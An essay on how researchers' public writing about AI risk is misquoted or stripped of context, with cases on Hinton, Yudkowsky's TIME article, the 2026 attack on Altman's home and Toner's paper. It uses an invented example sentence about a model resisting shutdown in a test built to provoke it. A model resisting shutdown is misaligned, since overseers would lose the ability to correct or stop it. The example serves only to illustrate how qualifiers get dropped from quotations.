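# The risks researchers run when they write publicly about AI risk

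## How public writing about AI risk comes to be misread

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence systems cause serious harm. The term covers many kinds of harm, but public argument in recent years has mostly been about catastrophe or human extinction. People could cause such harm by misusing a capable system, or a system could cause it by pursuing goals nobody meant to give it. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend.

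Some of the people who write about these dangers are professors, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. Others work at frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so they are writing about the dangers of their own employers' products. Many more people sign open letters and public statements than write about the dangers themselves. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, asked labs to stop training their most powerful systems for six months and had 27,565 signatures by early May of that year. The Center for AI Safety reported more than 50,000 signatures on a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until scientists broadly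 agree that it can be built safely and the public supports it.

Researchers write about AI risk in places with very different readers. Technical papers are for other specialists. System cards, the reports that labs publish with their models to describe the tests they ran and the behaviour they found, are mostly for specialists too. LessWrong and the Alignment Forum are discussion sites that host long arguments among people who share a vocabulary. Posts on X and newspaper articles can reach anybody, but a reporter chooses the words in a newspaper article. A claim made in one of these places often ends up in another.

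### What happens after publication

Writers have some reader in mind, and online they are often wrong about who it is. The media scholars Marwick and boyd (2010), in *I tweet honestly, I tweet passionately*, asked users of Twitter (now X) whom they imagined reading their posts, and got 226 answers from 181 people. Some named friends, some fans, some only themselves. They could not really know, since anyone could read or share a public post. Marwick and boyd did not aim for a representative sample, so the answers show a range of habits but give little evidence of how common each is. A researcher who posts a result on AI risk for forty colleagues cannot really know who will read it either, and reporters, investors and politicians also follow the subject.

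When an author deletes a post, copies of it remain, and the author loses the only version they still controlled. Marwick and boyd noted that people who reposted a tweet often altered it and sometimes dropped all reference to its source, while others pasted it into emails and blogs. People now also share screenshots, which usually leave out the rest of the thread and anything the author added later.

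Corrections are at a disadvantage because they appear after the first report has circulated, often on the misquoted author's personal account rather than in the newspaper. Editors who have already copied the report have little reason to revisit it. Scholars of the press have tried to measure how often misquotation happens and how widely corrections spread, but a single case shows the disadvantage clearly.

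Some readers look for the worst interpretation of a text. Marwick and boyd found people writing with a "nightmare reader" in mind, the most sensitive person who might read them, for example a parent, partner or boss. One respondent reported threats of a lawsuit and of lost work over a single tweet. An AI risk researcher's nightmare readers may have more at stake, such as a company whose product the text criticises or a campaigner on the other side of a bill. Such a reader will search a hundred pages for the sentence that sounds worst out of context.

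### Misquotation, loss of context and context collapse

Misquotation means attributing to someone words they did not use, or a paraphrase that changes what they claimed. Loss of context means repeating someone's actual words without the condition, definition or setting that fixed their meaning. The difference matters when the author complains, because anyone with the original can usually expose a false quotation by comparing the texts, while a reporter accused of dropping context can truthfully answer that the quotation is accurate.

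Context collapse happens when one text reaches several audiences with different background knowledge, and it can happen even if no reporter has been careless. Marwick and boyd use the term for the way Twitter merges many audiences into one, and they connect it to Joshua Meyrowitz's 1985 book on television. Meyrowitz's example was Stokely Carmichael, the Black Power advocate, who spoke in one style to black audiences and in another to white ones. On broadcast television, which reached both, Carmichael kept the style that engaged his black audience, and it alienated white viewers.

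Marwick and boyd were writing about how people present themselves. When context collapse affects research, the problem is more often that new readers misunderstand the vocabulary. "P(doom)" began on forums and among AI researchers as shorthand for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Its users never settled on one outcome, and some mean extinction while others include a permanent loss of human control. When the term became widely known in 2023, newcomers saw a percentage attached to a word they thought they understood. They could read the whole text and still take away a different claim. Context collapse also makes loss of context more likely, because a reader outside the original audience cannot tell which words mattered.

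### Why these claims quote badly

Researchers on AI risk seldom say flatly that something is so. Many of their figures are conditional estimates, probabilities that hold only if something else is assumed, such as that nobody adopts new safeguards. Their subject is often systems that do not exist yet. And much of their evidence comes from artificial settings, which testers build in order to find out whether a model will misbehave in them. Here is an invented sentence with all of these in it:

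> This model resisted shutdown in a test we built to provoke it. If developers add no new safeguards, there is perhaps a 10 per cent chance that systems far more capable than today's will resist shutdown in ordinary use.

| Qualifier removed | What a quoter can print | What the claim has become |
|---|---|---|
| The condition | "there is perhaps a 10 per cent chance that systems far more capable than today's will resist shutdown" | An overall forecast, whatever developers do |
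| The probability | "If developers add no new safeguards … systems far more capable than today's will resist shutdown" | A flat prediction, from someone who thinks the event unlikely |
| The future systems | "there is perhaps a 10 per cent chance that systems … will resist shutdown in ordinary use" | A warning about products already on sale |
| The artificial test | "resist shutdown in ordinary use, as this model did" | A report of a real incident |

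Leaving out the condition attached to an estimate can make a researcher seem much more worried than she is. Suppose she puts the danger at 10 per cent if developers add no new safeguards and 1 per cent if they do, and sees one chance in five that they add none. Her overall estimate is then 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8 per cent. A newspaper that prints the 10 per cent without the "if" clause has more than tripled that estimate, using only her own words. The clause is also easy to cut, since the sentence stays grammatical without it.

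An estimate can be misread when it is quoted without its qualifier. In The Spectator's *'We may be history'* (2023), the interviewer asked Hinton how likely it was that AI could wipe out billions of people. Hinton did not want to give a number. When pressed, he offered what he called a very sloppy summary of the philosopher Blaise Pascal: if there are two alternatives and you have very little understanding of what is going on, you should say 50 per cent. That answer expresses ignorance, but if it were quoted as "Hinton says 50 per cent", readers would take it for a forecast.

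News reports can also leave out half of an argument. In November 2026 Hinton told the Guardian that he was not a pessimist and that AI could lead to a wonderful future, but also that people might have been better off never developing it. Mediafax's Romanian report, *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI"*, put the gloomy view in its headline but included both views in the text. TRT Haber's Turkish report, *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Hinton*, included only the gloomy one.

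### A short case: Hinton leaves Google

On 1 May 2023 The New York Times reported that Hinton had left Google after a decade there. The article, by Cade Metz, also covered Hinton's warnings about fake images and text, lost jobs and machines that might become smarter than people. Hinton objected on Twitter the same day that Metz "implies that I left Google so that I could criticize Google" (quoted in Hypebeast's *"Godfather of AI" Resigns From Role At Google*, 2023). He wrote that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, which he said had "acted very responsibly".

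Hinton then softened the complaint. In a second tweet, which appears in B&T's *If I Hadn't Done It, Somebody Else Would Have*, he said only that the article "could easily be interpreted as implying" such a motive. So he was objecting to an inference he expected readers to draw, not accusing Metz of inventing a quotation.

Hinton's correction was more successful than most. CNN included his account of his motive in its report. The BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google* said that he did not want to criticise the company. Popular Science's *'Godfather of AI' quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* said that he had quit "to more freely criticize the industry" but also reported the tweet. Later coverage mostly dropped the idea that he had left to attack Google.

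Press coverage settled on a simple account of Geoffrey Hinton's resignation from Google, in which he left to sound the alarm about AI. Fortune (2023) wrote that he had resigned "specifically to share his concerns". But in a Spectator interview that began minutes after the Times published its story, Hinton had called his reasons "complicated". He was finding technical work harder at his age. He also wanted to praise Google, which he thought would be more credible if he no longer worked there, and to be free of the self-censorship that comes with any employer. He told the BBC that it was time to retire. In December 2025 he told Zhao (2025), in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, that he had always planned to retire at 75 and "didn't leave Google just to speak freely", though he had timed his departure so that he could.

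Accounts of Hinton's departure from Google now largely leave out his retirement. Afifi-Sabet writes in *Quote of the day by computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton on AI* that Hinton could not go on working for Google while he held such concerns. *»Boter umetne inteligence« opozarja*, an article in the Slovene newspaper Slovenske novice from the autumn of 2026, says he left because AI was becoming "quite scary", words he had used to the BBC about some of the dangers of chatbots. Hinton had some part in this himself, since people copied his short tweet, which gave only one reason for leaving.

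Hinton did not publicly correct two smaller errors. B&T wrote that part of Hinton regretted his life's work; the BBC dropped the "part" and wrote that he now regretted his work. "I don't really have regrets," he told the Spectator that day. The second error is probably a misquotation in the strict sense. An Agence France-Presse report had Hinton telling the Times that advances in AI posed "profound risks to society and humanity". The South China Morning Post and TRT World's *'Godfather of AI' quits Google to warn of tech dangers* (2023) both carried the report. The quoted words come from the March open letter, which used "can pose" and which Hinton had not signed. CNN correctly credited them to the letter. Hinton told the BBC that he did not think people should stop developing AI, so the agency had attributed a campaign's language to someone who rejected its main demand. The Irish broadcaster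 RTÉ repeated the phrase under his photograph in *'Godfather of AI' quits Google, warns of tech dangers*. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) printed it in the same article as his correction about Google.

This did Hinton little harm, but most researchers have none of the advantages that protected him. He was famous, he responded within hours, and important news outlets were already calling him.

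### Misread, opposed or punished

Some bad receptions come from disagreement rather than misreading, as with some of Hinton's critics. Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, told the Associated Press that she was upset he had not spoken out during his years of influence at the company. She thought he was passing over harms that people already suffer, such as discrimination and hate language, "to worry about something farther off". Her remarks appear in TRT World's *Scientists warn of AI dangers but disagree on solutions*. She understood his claim but disagreed with his priorities, so no clarification from Hinton would have answered her.

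One way to tell misreading from disagreement is to ask whether the critic would still object after reading the author's full statement, including its conditions. If not, the critic misread the author, and a correction can help. Otherwise the critic disagrees with the author, who should respond with an argument. Authors have a motive to treat disagreement as misreading, because saying they were taken out of context is more comfortable than admitting that the critic understood them and they may be wrong.

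An author can also be punished by someone who understands the text and has power over them, through the loss of a job, a grant or access, or through a legal threat. The same Associated Press report mentions Timnit Gebru, who had studied the harms of large language models and whom, by Mitchell's account, Google forced out in 2020. Gebru studied present harms rather than extinction, but an employee who writes about extinction risk from her employer's technology is in the same position. Clearer wording does little to protect an author in that position, though a contract, a law or another job might help.

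The prospect of punishment also deters researchers from writing in the first place. Hinton told the Spectator that even if Google never tells you what to say, "there's inevitable self-censorship if you work for an organisation". Documented cases therefore leave out whatever researchers decided not to write.

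## Eliezer Yudkowsky's TIME article of 2023 and the claim that it called for nuclear war

Hinton corrected a misreading of his motives with a short tweet. Eliezer Yudkowsky had a harder task in the spring of 2023, because the false claim about him was close to something he had written. Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, had been warning about AI for some twenty years. On 29 March, TIME published his article explaining why he had not signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter. He wrote that the six-month pause it proposed would be better than nothing, but that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He expected that if anyone built an AI far smarter than people under anything like present conditions, everyone on Earth would die.

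The article came up at a White House press briefing, as Henshall mentioned in a later profile for TIME. It also led to the claim that Yudkowsky had called for nuclear war.

### What Yudkowsky proposed

Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, the long computations that produce the most capable models. Governments would shut down the biggest clusters of GPUs, the chips that do this work, and cap the computing power anyone could use to train a system. They would lower the cap as training methods became more efficient, and they would track every GPU sold. Government and military projects would not be exempt.

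Yudkowsky discussed enforcement near the end of the article. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, he wrote, governments should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the ban and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". In the next paragraph, he asked them to state explicitly in their diplomacy that preventing extinction by AI ranks above "preventing a full nuclear exchange". He wrote that allied nuclear powers should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" if necessary to reduce the risk of large training runs.

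In this passage, governments order an airstrike on a datacenter, and nuclear war appears only as a risk they accept.

### Nuclear strikes, nuclear war and violence

Nothing in the article supports the claim that Yudkowsky called for nuclear strikes. VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* nevertheless said he wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries that won't stop researching the new technology", a threat he had not proposed. It then quoted both disputed passages at length, so a patient reader could have caught the error.

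VICE's headline is harder to dismiss. Yudkowsky did rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and someone with that ranking who could prevent only one would let the war happen. But the headline omits his reason, which is his belief that the AI would kill everyone. Without it, he seems to prefer nuclear war to ordinary progress in AI. A Latin Times reporter quoted him but left out the same context, writing that he considered international cooperation to shut down AI development more important than "preventing a full nuclear exchange". The reporter had replaced human extinction with a policy in Yudkowsky's comparison.

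Reporters could get this right without much effort. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, simply put the airstrike phrase in its headline.

Some people went further and wrongly said that Yudkowsky endorsed violence by individuals. He was writing about treaties, intelligence reports and allied countries, which are matters for governments. In February 2023, before the article, he had written on Twitter that people who work on alignment never advocate violence. He explained that he meant individuals initiating force, and that he would gladly back an international treaty against large training runs.

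Whether Yudkowsky endorsed violence depends on what the word covers. Bombing a building is violent whoever orders it, and one reader on LessWrong objected to definitions of violence that exclude bombing by governments. Still, "he called for violence" suggests riots or murder to most people, and anyone who heard only that phrase would misunderstand what he wanted.

Two points in the article are open to honest dispute. Yudkowsky did not say who would start the nuclear exchange, so a suspicious reader could suppose the allies would. He also aimed the airstrike at a country outside the agreement. A country can't violate a treaty it hasn't signed, so the strike would not be ordinary treaty enforcement, as some defenders described it. Even Henshall's careful summary, in which governments could strike "in the case of violations", obscures this point.

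### The clarification on Twitter

Yudkowsky answered his critics on Twitter on 30 and 31 March. TIME's version of the article was behind a paywall in some countries, so MIRI's blog and LessWrong published copies with added notes from those tweets. People who knew the article only from VICE had little reason to visit either site.

On 30 March, Yudkowsky wrote that all law ultimately rests on force, and that he had been frank about what enforcing the law he wanted could involve. He said that people who quoted his frank statements as a call for violence should be ashamed. He distinguished lawful from unlawful force, but added that this distinction does not always match the one between right and wrong.

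The next day, Yudkowsky explained that he had meant governments should destroy the datacenter even if the country that owned it had nuclear weapons and threatened to retaliate with them. The risk was that the other side would start a nuclear exchange. He still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first.

Yudkowsky conceded to his critics that most international agreements bind only the countries that sign them, and that it would be extraordinary for an alliance to declare its intent to strike a non-signatory. He cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent. He did not expect governments to adopt his proposal.

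Yudkowsky conceded nothing about the wording. He thought his meaning would be clear to anyone who had not "been lied-to about what it says". The article was less clear than that. A LessWrong member who supported an enforced ban thought that some readers there had probably got the wrong impression by reading fast, without being misled by anyone. And when Yudkowsky quoted his own sentence about nuclear risk to explain it, he added "initiated by the other country" in square brackets. The TIME article did not include those words, which settle the question.

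Even people who knew the subject well could believe the false version. One LessWrong commenter wrote that he began to doubt Yudkowsky because of the TIME article and "his calls for nuclear strikes on AI centers". Another member told him that Yudkowsky had made no such call and asked him to stop lying. The commenter reread the article, found airstrikes and acts of war but no nuclear strikes, and withdrew the claim, saying that he had misremembered. He had combined "airstrike" and "nuclear exchange", which appear a few lines apart in the article, into one proposal.

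Correcting the misquotation barely changed his view of the article. He still disliked it and thought that Yudkowsky came dangerously close to hoping for war over computer chips.

### Critics who read the article correctly

Another participant in that discussion accepted that Yudkowsky had not called for a nuclear first strike, but thought this hardly mattered, because if the allies bombed a nuclear-armed country that had never signed the treaty and it retaliated, nuclear bombs would fall anyway. He called the proposal deranged and outside international norms.

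A critic on a forum for effective altruists argued that such threats would fail. He imagined China ordering the United States to dismantle OpenAI within six months or face airstrikes on Silicon Valley, and put the chance that Washington would comply below 1 per cent. He expected American leaders to suspect a bluff and to fear that giving in would invite further ultimatums. They might speed up AI research and hide their datacenters, and China would then have to back down or start a war.

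The same critic thought Yudkowsky had overlooked what else governments could do if they were frightened enough to take such risks. They could spend billions on alignment research, or cut off a defiant country's access to chips and the internet. Those measures would lower the danger from AI and so weaken the case for risking nuclear war. He also objected on moral grounds that a small country building an AI to cure a local disease could be bombed under a treaty it had never joined. He did not condemn Yudkowsky for proposing this, given how certain Yudkowsky was of catastrophe, but he pointed out that most of the forum's members were far less certain.

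That certainty can affect whether an airstrike seems worth the risk. One of Yudkowsky's defenders on LessWrong asked readers to compare a forbidden GPU cluster with, for example, a 20 per cent risk of full nuclear war. If we assume for simplicity that an airstrike would certainly stop the cluster, someone who gives the cluster a 99 per cent chance of killing everyone should accept the 20 per cent risk even if extinction is no worse than nuclear war. Someone who puts the danger at 5 per cent should accept it only if extinction is more than four times as bad, because 0.20 ÷ 0.05 = 4. Some people think extinction is far worse than that, since it would also prevent all later generations from existing. They need a different reason to reject the policy, and the obvious one is the prediction that threats would fail.

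Other critics objected to Yudkowsky's judgement as a writer, fearing that the article would alienate people who were open to the subject and that opponents would use the airstrike sentence to avoid the argument around it. One blogger who shared most of Yudkowsky's fears would have asked for the same international ban but left out the two sentences that opponents quoted most. The evidence on whether the article put people off is thin. A forum member showed it to four friends who did not work on AI. One concluded that developers should slow down drastically, and another wanted safeguards but thought the article overwrought.

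### Whether vaguer wording would have been better

Yudkowsky replied that vagueness would have been worse. He wrote that George Orwell considered it a totalitarian habit to hide the harm done by brutal policies behind euphemisms. He therefore thought that a writer who wants a treaty should state the harm that enforcing it could cause, so that opponents can argue that the harm is too great. He also argued that countries should announce in advance what would make them use force. If the allies would bomb a Russian datacenter, for example, Russia should know that before building one. He blamed both world wars on a lack of such clarity.

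The argument from honesty is stronger than the argument about deterrence. If Yudkowsky had written only of "robust enforcement", readers with good reasons to object to airstrikes might not have noticed that he was proposing them. The argument about deterrence suits a government announcing a policy, but he was a private citizen writing in a magazine.

Yudkowsky's argument for clarity is also a reason to criticize his own wording. He was explicit about the airstrike, and even VICE reported that part correctly. The false reports concerned nuclear weapons, where he had not said who would start the exchange. Adding the seven words "even if that country threatens nuclear retaliation" would have helped a reader in a hurry, though a determined opponent would have ignored them.

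### The attack on Sam Altman's house

The dispute about Yudkowsky's words became more serious three years later. At about 3.37 a.m. on 10 April 2026, a man threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses in San Francisco owned by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate and hurt nobody. At about 5 a.m., a man struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told guards that he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at the scene. This account comes from an FBI agent's sworn statement in *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026).

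California prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempted arson and with the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard, according to the Associated Press report in Newsmax, *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026). Federal prosecutors added charges over the incendiary device. He has pleaded not guilty. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported in July that his lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis. That month, a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. Police had also been looking for a possible accomplice and wanted to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout, according to Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026).

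Moreno-Gama was carrying a three-part document that Villalobos believed he had written. One part concerned "our impending extinction" and the danger of AI. Another listed the names and addresses of apparent AI executives, board members and investors. The document's author wrote that if he was going to advocate killing, he must "lead by example". Villalobos named no writer on AI risk as an influence, but the affidavit includes only what an arrest warrant required. In April the authorities had not released the rest of the document, and Fox LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* listed as unknown what had moved Moreno-Gama from online argument to violence.

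The best evidence about his reading comes from his own statements. In January 2026, journalists from Longview Investigations interviewed him for a podcast series on AI. He told them he was drawn in by "the arguments of people like Yudkowsky, Max Tegmark, Connor Leahy" (Tegmark, a physicist, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and Leahy founded the AI company Conjecture). He had come across such people through online videos, and he thought their opponents mostly lacked good answers. Four months before the attack, he recommended *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares, to his Instagram followers, according to Dee's *It's Too Late, Techno-pessimists*.

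His own writing became more urgent. He published Substack posts with titles such as "A Eulogy for Man". He called AI development "a race to the grave", according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'*. Fortune (2026) reported that on 3 December 2025 he wrote "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act" on the Discord server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development.

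Longview's reporters had found him on the server of a different group, Stop AI, where he was asking whether he would be banned for talking about violence. He told one of them that he was interested in "Luigi-ing some tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of murdering the health insurance executive Brian Thompson. He was more guarded in the interview. When asked whether someone should kill Altman, he paused and said no, because one person would not make much difference.

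By his own account, he had absorbed Yudkowsky's central argument, and he was thinking about violence by January. Neither Longview's account nor the affidavit mentions the TIME article. How he went from believing that AI would kill everyone to allegedly trying to kill a man remains unexplained, and his mental state may turn out to account for much of it.

### Who blamed the writers, and how they answered

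Altman first responded in a blog post, which SFist's *Young Man Who Allegedly Came From Texas to Kill Sam Altman* (2026) quoted at length. In it he recalled an "incendiary article" about him, probably a critical profile in the New Yorker, and wrote that he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives". He asked people to tone down their rhetoric, but also wrote that fear about AI was justified and that much of the criticism of his industry came from sincere concern.

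Others blamed writers on AI risk directly, and Wright (2026) collected several of their statements in *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack*. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter against AI alarmism, saw "a long radicalization process" behind the attack, shaped by talk of existential risk. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, connected it with the dark view of humanity he attributed to "the Doomers". He told the San Francisco Standard, in remarks that Fortune (2026) repeated, that some of the conversation was "not necessarily responsible". In a milder official statement, OpenAI condemned violence and called robust debate part of a healthy democracy, KRDO reported.

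Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser at the White House, tweeted that the attack was "the logical outcome of 'If we build it everyone dies'". As Wright quotes him, he got the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book wrong, writing "we" where they wrote "anyone". The difference matters to the logic because if any company can cause the disaster, killing the head of one does not prevent it. The others will carry on.

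Within days, PauseAI published its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), which condemned all violence and described the group's dealings with the suspect. He had joined its public server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None contained an explicit call to violence, but moderators had found one ambiguous and warned him. He had held no role in the group and attended none of its events. The group also disclosed that, after banning him, a moderator had begun to delete his messages but stopped when colleagues realised that investigators might need them. PauseAI accused a few commentators of using the attack to discredit peaceful campaigners.

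In *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible." Yudkowsky condemned it too, according to Longview. Even a hostile commentator in Dossier thought such condemnations seemed sincere, but argued that they left a "logical trap" in place, because anyone who believes a few companies are about to kill everybody will find reasons to attack them, whatever the writers say about peaceful means.

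This is a better argument than the claim that Yudkowsky called for violence, because it does not depend on misquoting him. Extreme stakes can make extreme acts seem proportionate, and a writer who tells a large audience that everyone will die should expect it to include a few disturbed people. But the argument does not establish how much the writing influenced this suspect. A week earlier, an armed attacker had targeted the home of an Indianapolis politician who supported a local data centre. Many of those who cheered the attack on Altman were ordinary Instagram and Reddit users, as Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes, while people in AI safety quickly condemned it.

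Wright distinguished moral responsibility from causal influence. He argued that writers are not morally responsible when a reader does something they neither advocated nor meant to encourage. It is still fair to ask whether their words made the act more likely, since a conscientious writer could use the answer to choose better words. But the question also applies to the industry. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had given $50 million to a political fund that opposes AI regulation. Wright saw no reason to treat Yudkowsky's arguments as a bigger cause than the impression that rich men were keeping those arguments from a fair hearing. Nobody has the evidence to determine how much either contributed.

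Transformer's article argued instead that a small technical community had made the mistake of raising an alarm before building a broad movement through which frightened people could act politically. PauseAI made a similar case for its own existence, warning that without organised peaceful campaigns, isolated and desperate people would have nobody to urge restraint. Its moderators had warned this suspect, but he still posted about violence elsewhere.

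Writers can also explain why private violence would fail, instead of only condemning it. Yudkowsky had already given the main premise in TIME, where he wrote that many researchers feared catastrophe but kept working because others would continue even if they quit.

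## Helen Toner's 2023 paper and pressure from the companies that researchers write about

Unlike most of Yudkowsky's critics, Helen Toner's best-known critic had some power over the person he criticized. Sam Altman ran OpenAI while Toner sat on its board, and he had largely understood what she wrote. Toner works on AI policy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank that she helped to found in 2019. As Toner (2024) told a Senate committee, she served from 2021 on the nonprofit board that governed OpenAI. In October 2023 CSET published a paper by Toner, Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels that included a few pages on OpenAI and its rival Anthropic. Within weeks of its publication, Altman was trying to remove her from the board.

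### What the paper argued

CSET's *Decoding Intentions* is mostly about governments. It examines how a country or a company can convince others that it means what it says about AI, when anyone can make promises. It recommends costly signals, which are statements or actions that will hurt the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it fails to keep its word.

In its summary, CSET described four ways to make a signal costly. A sender can tie its hands with a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test its models. It can accept a sunk cost at the start, such as building a testing facility. It can take on an installment cost, which falls in the future, for example by agreeing to years of outside verification. Or it can accept a reducible cost, which also comes at the start but can be partly recovered later, such as investment in models whose workings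 are easier to interpret.

The pages that angered Altman were in a case study of how companies release large language models. "Decoding Intentions" treated the system card for OpenAI's GPT-4 as a real signal of concern for safety, and said that researchers interested in the model's risks had received it well. But it said the card had done less to persuade anyone else, because the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. Competitors had rushed to catch up, and Google had created a "green lane" to speed products through its safety and ethics reviews. The paper described this as very like the race to the bottom that OpenAI said it wanted to avoid. It also listed other complaints about the company, including its use of copyrighted material and the working conditions of the people who labelled its data.

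Anthropic had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released something similar. Toner and her co-authors wrote that the delay showed Anthropic was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have caused. They classed the delay as an installment cost, since Anthropic could not recover what it lost by waiting. But they criticized the company for explaining its decision in the middle of a long document on its website, where hardly anyone noticed.

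News reports usually said that Toner had criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. That is a fair summary of the paper's comparison of the two companies, but it leaves out the credit given to OpenAI for its system card and the criticism of Anthropic's publicity.

### Altman's complaint

Altman met Toner to discuss the paper, then described the meeting in an email to colleagues that The New York Times saw. He wrote that he had reprimanded her because the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, was investigating the company. He added that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight" (quoted in Futurism). According to BNN Bloomberg (2023), he feared that regulators would take criticism from a director as a sign of deeper problems.

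Altman objected to a director publishing any criticism at all. He did not say that Toner had been misquoted or that he had missed a condition in her argument, so a clarification could not have answered his complaint.

The Wall Street Journal reported that Toner told the board she had been writing for academics, had not expected a wider audience, and wished she had phrased some things better. Some OpenAI executives told her that everything about the company ended up in the press. After Altman complained, she emailed the other directors about the paper and offered to answer questions. She could easily have emailed them before publication, though that might only have started the argument earlier.

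It is fair to ask whether a director should have published the paper, and Altman was not alone in thinking she should not have. Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist and a director when the paper came out, later turned against Altman. But he still called the paper "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a board member when lawyers questioned him under oath in October 2025, according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. He remembered that it praised Anthropic but did not remember what it criticised.

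In Toner's favour, she wrote the paper as part of her job at CSET. She also sat on the board of a nonprofit whose stated mission was to benefit humanity, so she had less reason than most directors to protect the company's image. Altman could answer that regulators would not separate her work as a researcher from her role on the board.

### The paper and the firing of Altman

Altman next talked to other directors about removing Toner, and people still dispute what he told them. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said he misrepresented the directors' views to one another. One source said he had told some directors that their colleague Tasha McCauley thought Toner obviously had to go (The Star, *OpenAI's Altman ouster was result of drawn-out tensions*, 2023). Two people familiar with the discussions told TIME that Altman had falsely claimed one director wanted Toner out immediately (Bajekal, *CEO of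 the Year 2023*, 2023).

A person familiar with Altman's view told the New Yorker that Altman admitted being "ham-fisted" in trying to remove a director but denied manipulating the board. Sutskever testified that he had discussed Toner's removal with Altman and had supported it at least at one point. Altman therefore had some backing on the board, but this does not show whether he invented McCauley's support.

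The board had only six members: Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the head of the website Quora. If Altman could count on Brockman and Sutskever, the board was split three to three, and without Toner he would have had a majority of three to two and could have chosen new directors. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, whom Willison (2023) quoted, concluded that Altman was using the paper as a pretext for taking control. The vote count is consistent with this, but it is equally consistent with Altman simply being angry about the paper, as his email suggests he was.

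On 17 November, Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever fired Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with the board (Fortune, 2023). Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave. Altman returned within days, and Toner and McCauley lost their board seats.

In a podcast interview excerpted by Marcus in *Kara Swisher, Sam Altman, and the OpenAI Board*, Toner said that the press "way overplayed" the paper, which early coverage made look like the cause of the crisis. By her account, the directors were already seriously discussing whether to fire Altman when the paper came out. In remarks quoted by Hetzner (2024) in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, she said that he damaged their trust further when he "started lying to other board members" to push her out. TIME's sources likewise said that the episode was one of several that persuaded the four directors,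 and that it had not prompted the decision.

Sutskever testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, which supports Toner's account of the timing. At the independent directors' request, he had also written a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". But most of the memo's screenshots came from one executive, Mira Murati, and Sutskever admitted he had not checked several of her claims with the people involved. In *OpenAI #12*, a commentary on later reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey, Zvi also concluded that the firing was about Altman's conduct and had nothing to do with existential risk.

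Altman rejects this picture of himself. The law firm WilmerHale investigated the firing for OpenAI's new board. In March 2024, OpenAI announced that the firm had found a breakdown of trust between Altman and the old directors, but no conduct that required his removal. The dispute came up again in spring 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's turn to profit, where the jury heard from Toner and McCauley (Fortune, 2026). Altman called his removal an "incredible betrayal" (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*). The jury rejected Musk's claims (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but its verdict did not decide what Altman had told the directors about Toner.

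The paper led to a reprimand for Toner and an attempt to remove her from the board, but she lost her seat because she had helped to fire Altman and he won the dispute that followed. Her employer, CSET, stood by her, and she was its interim executive director by the time 80,000 Hours interviewed her. People who worked at the companies had more reason to worry. Margaret Mitchell, a former Google ethics researcher, told the New Yorker that Altman's return would have "a chilling effect" on employees who might otherwise speak out.

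Toner's opponents used one of her spoken remarks, without its context, to portray her as reckless. After Altman's firing, executives told the board that OpenAI would collapse without him and that this would be contrary to its mission. Toner answered that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. She meant that the directors' duty was to the nonprofit's mission, which might not require the company to survive. She told The Wall Street Journal that a company lawyer had warned the directors that they could be breaching their legal duties if OpenAI fell apart. She regarded this as an attempt at intimidation, a charge that Robison (2023) also reported in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*.

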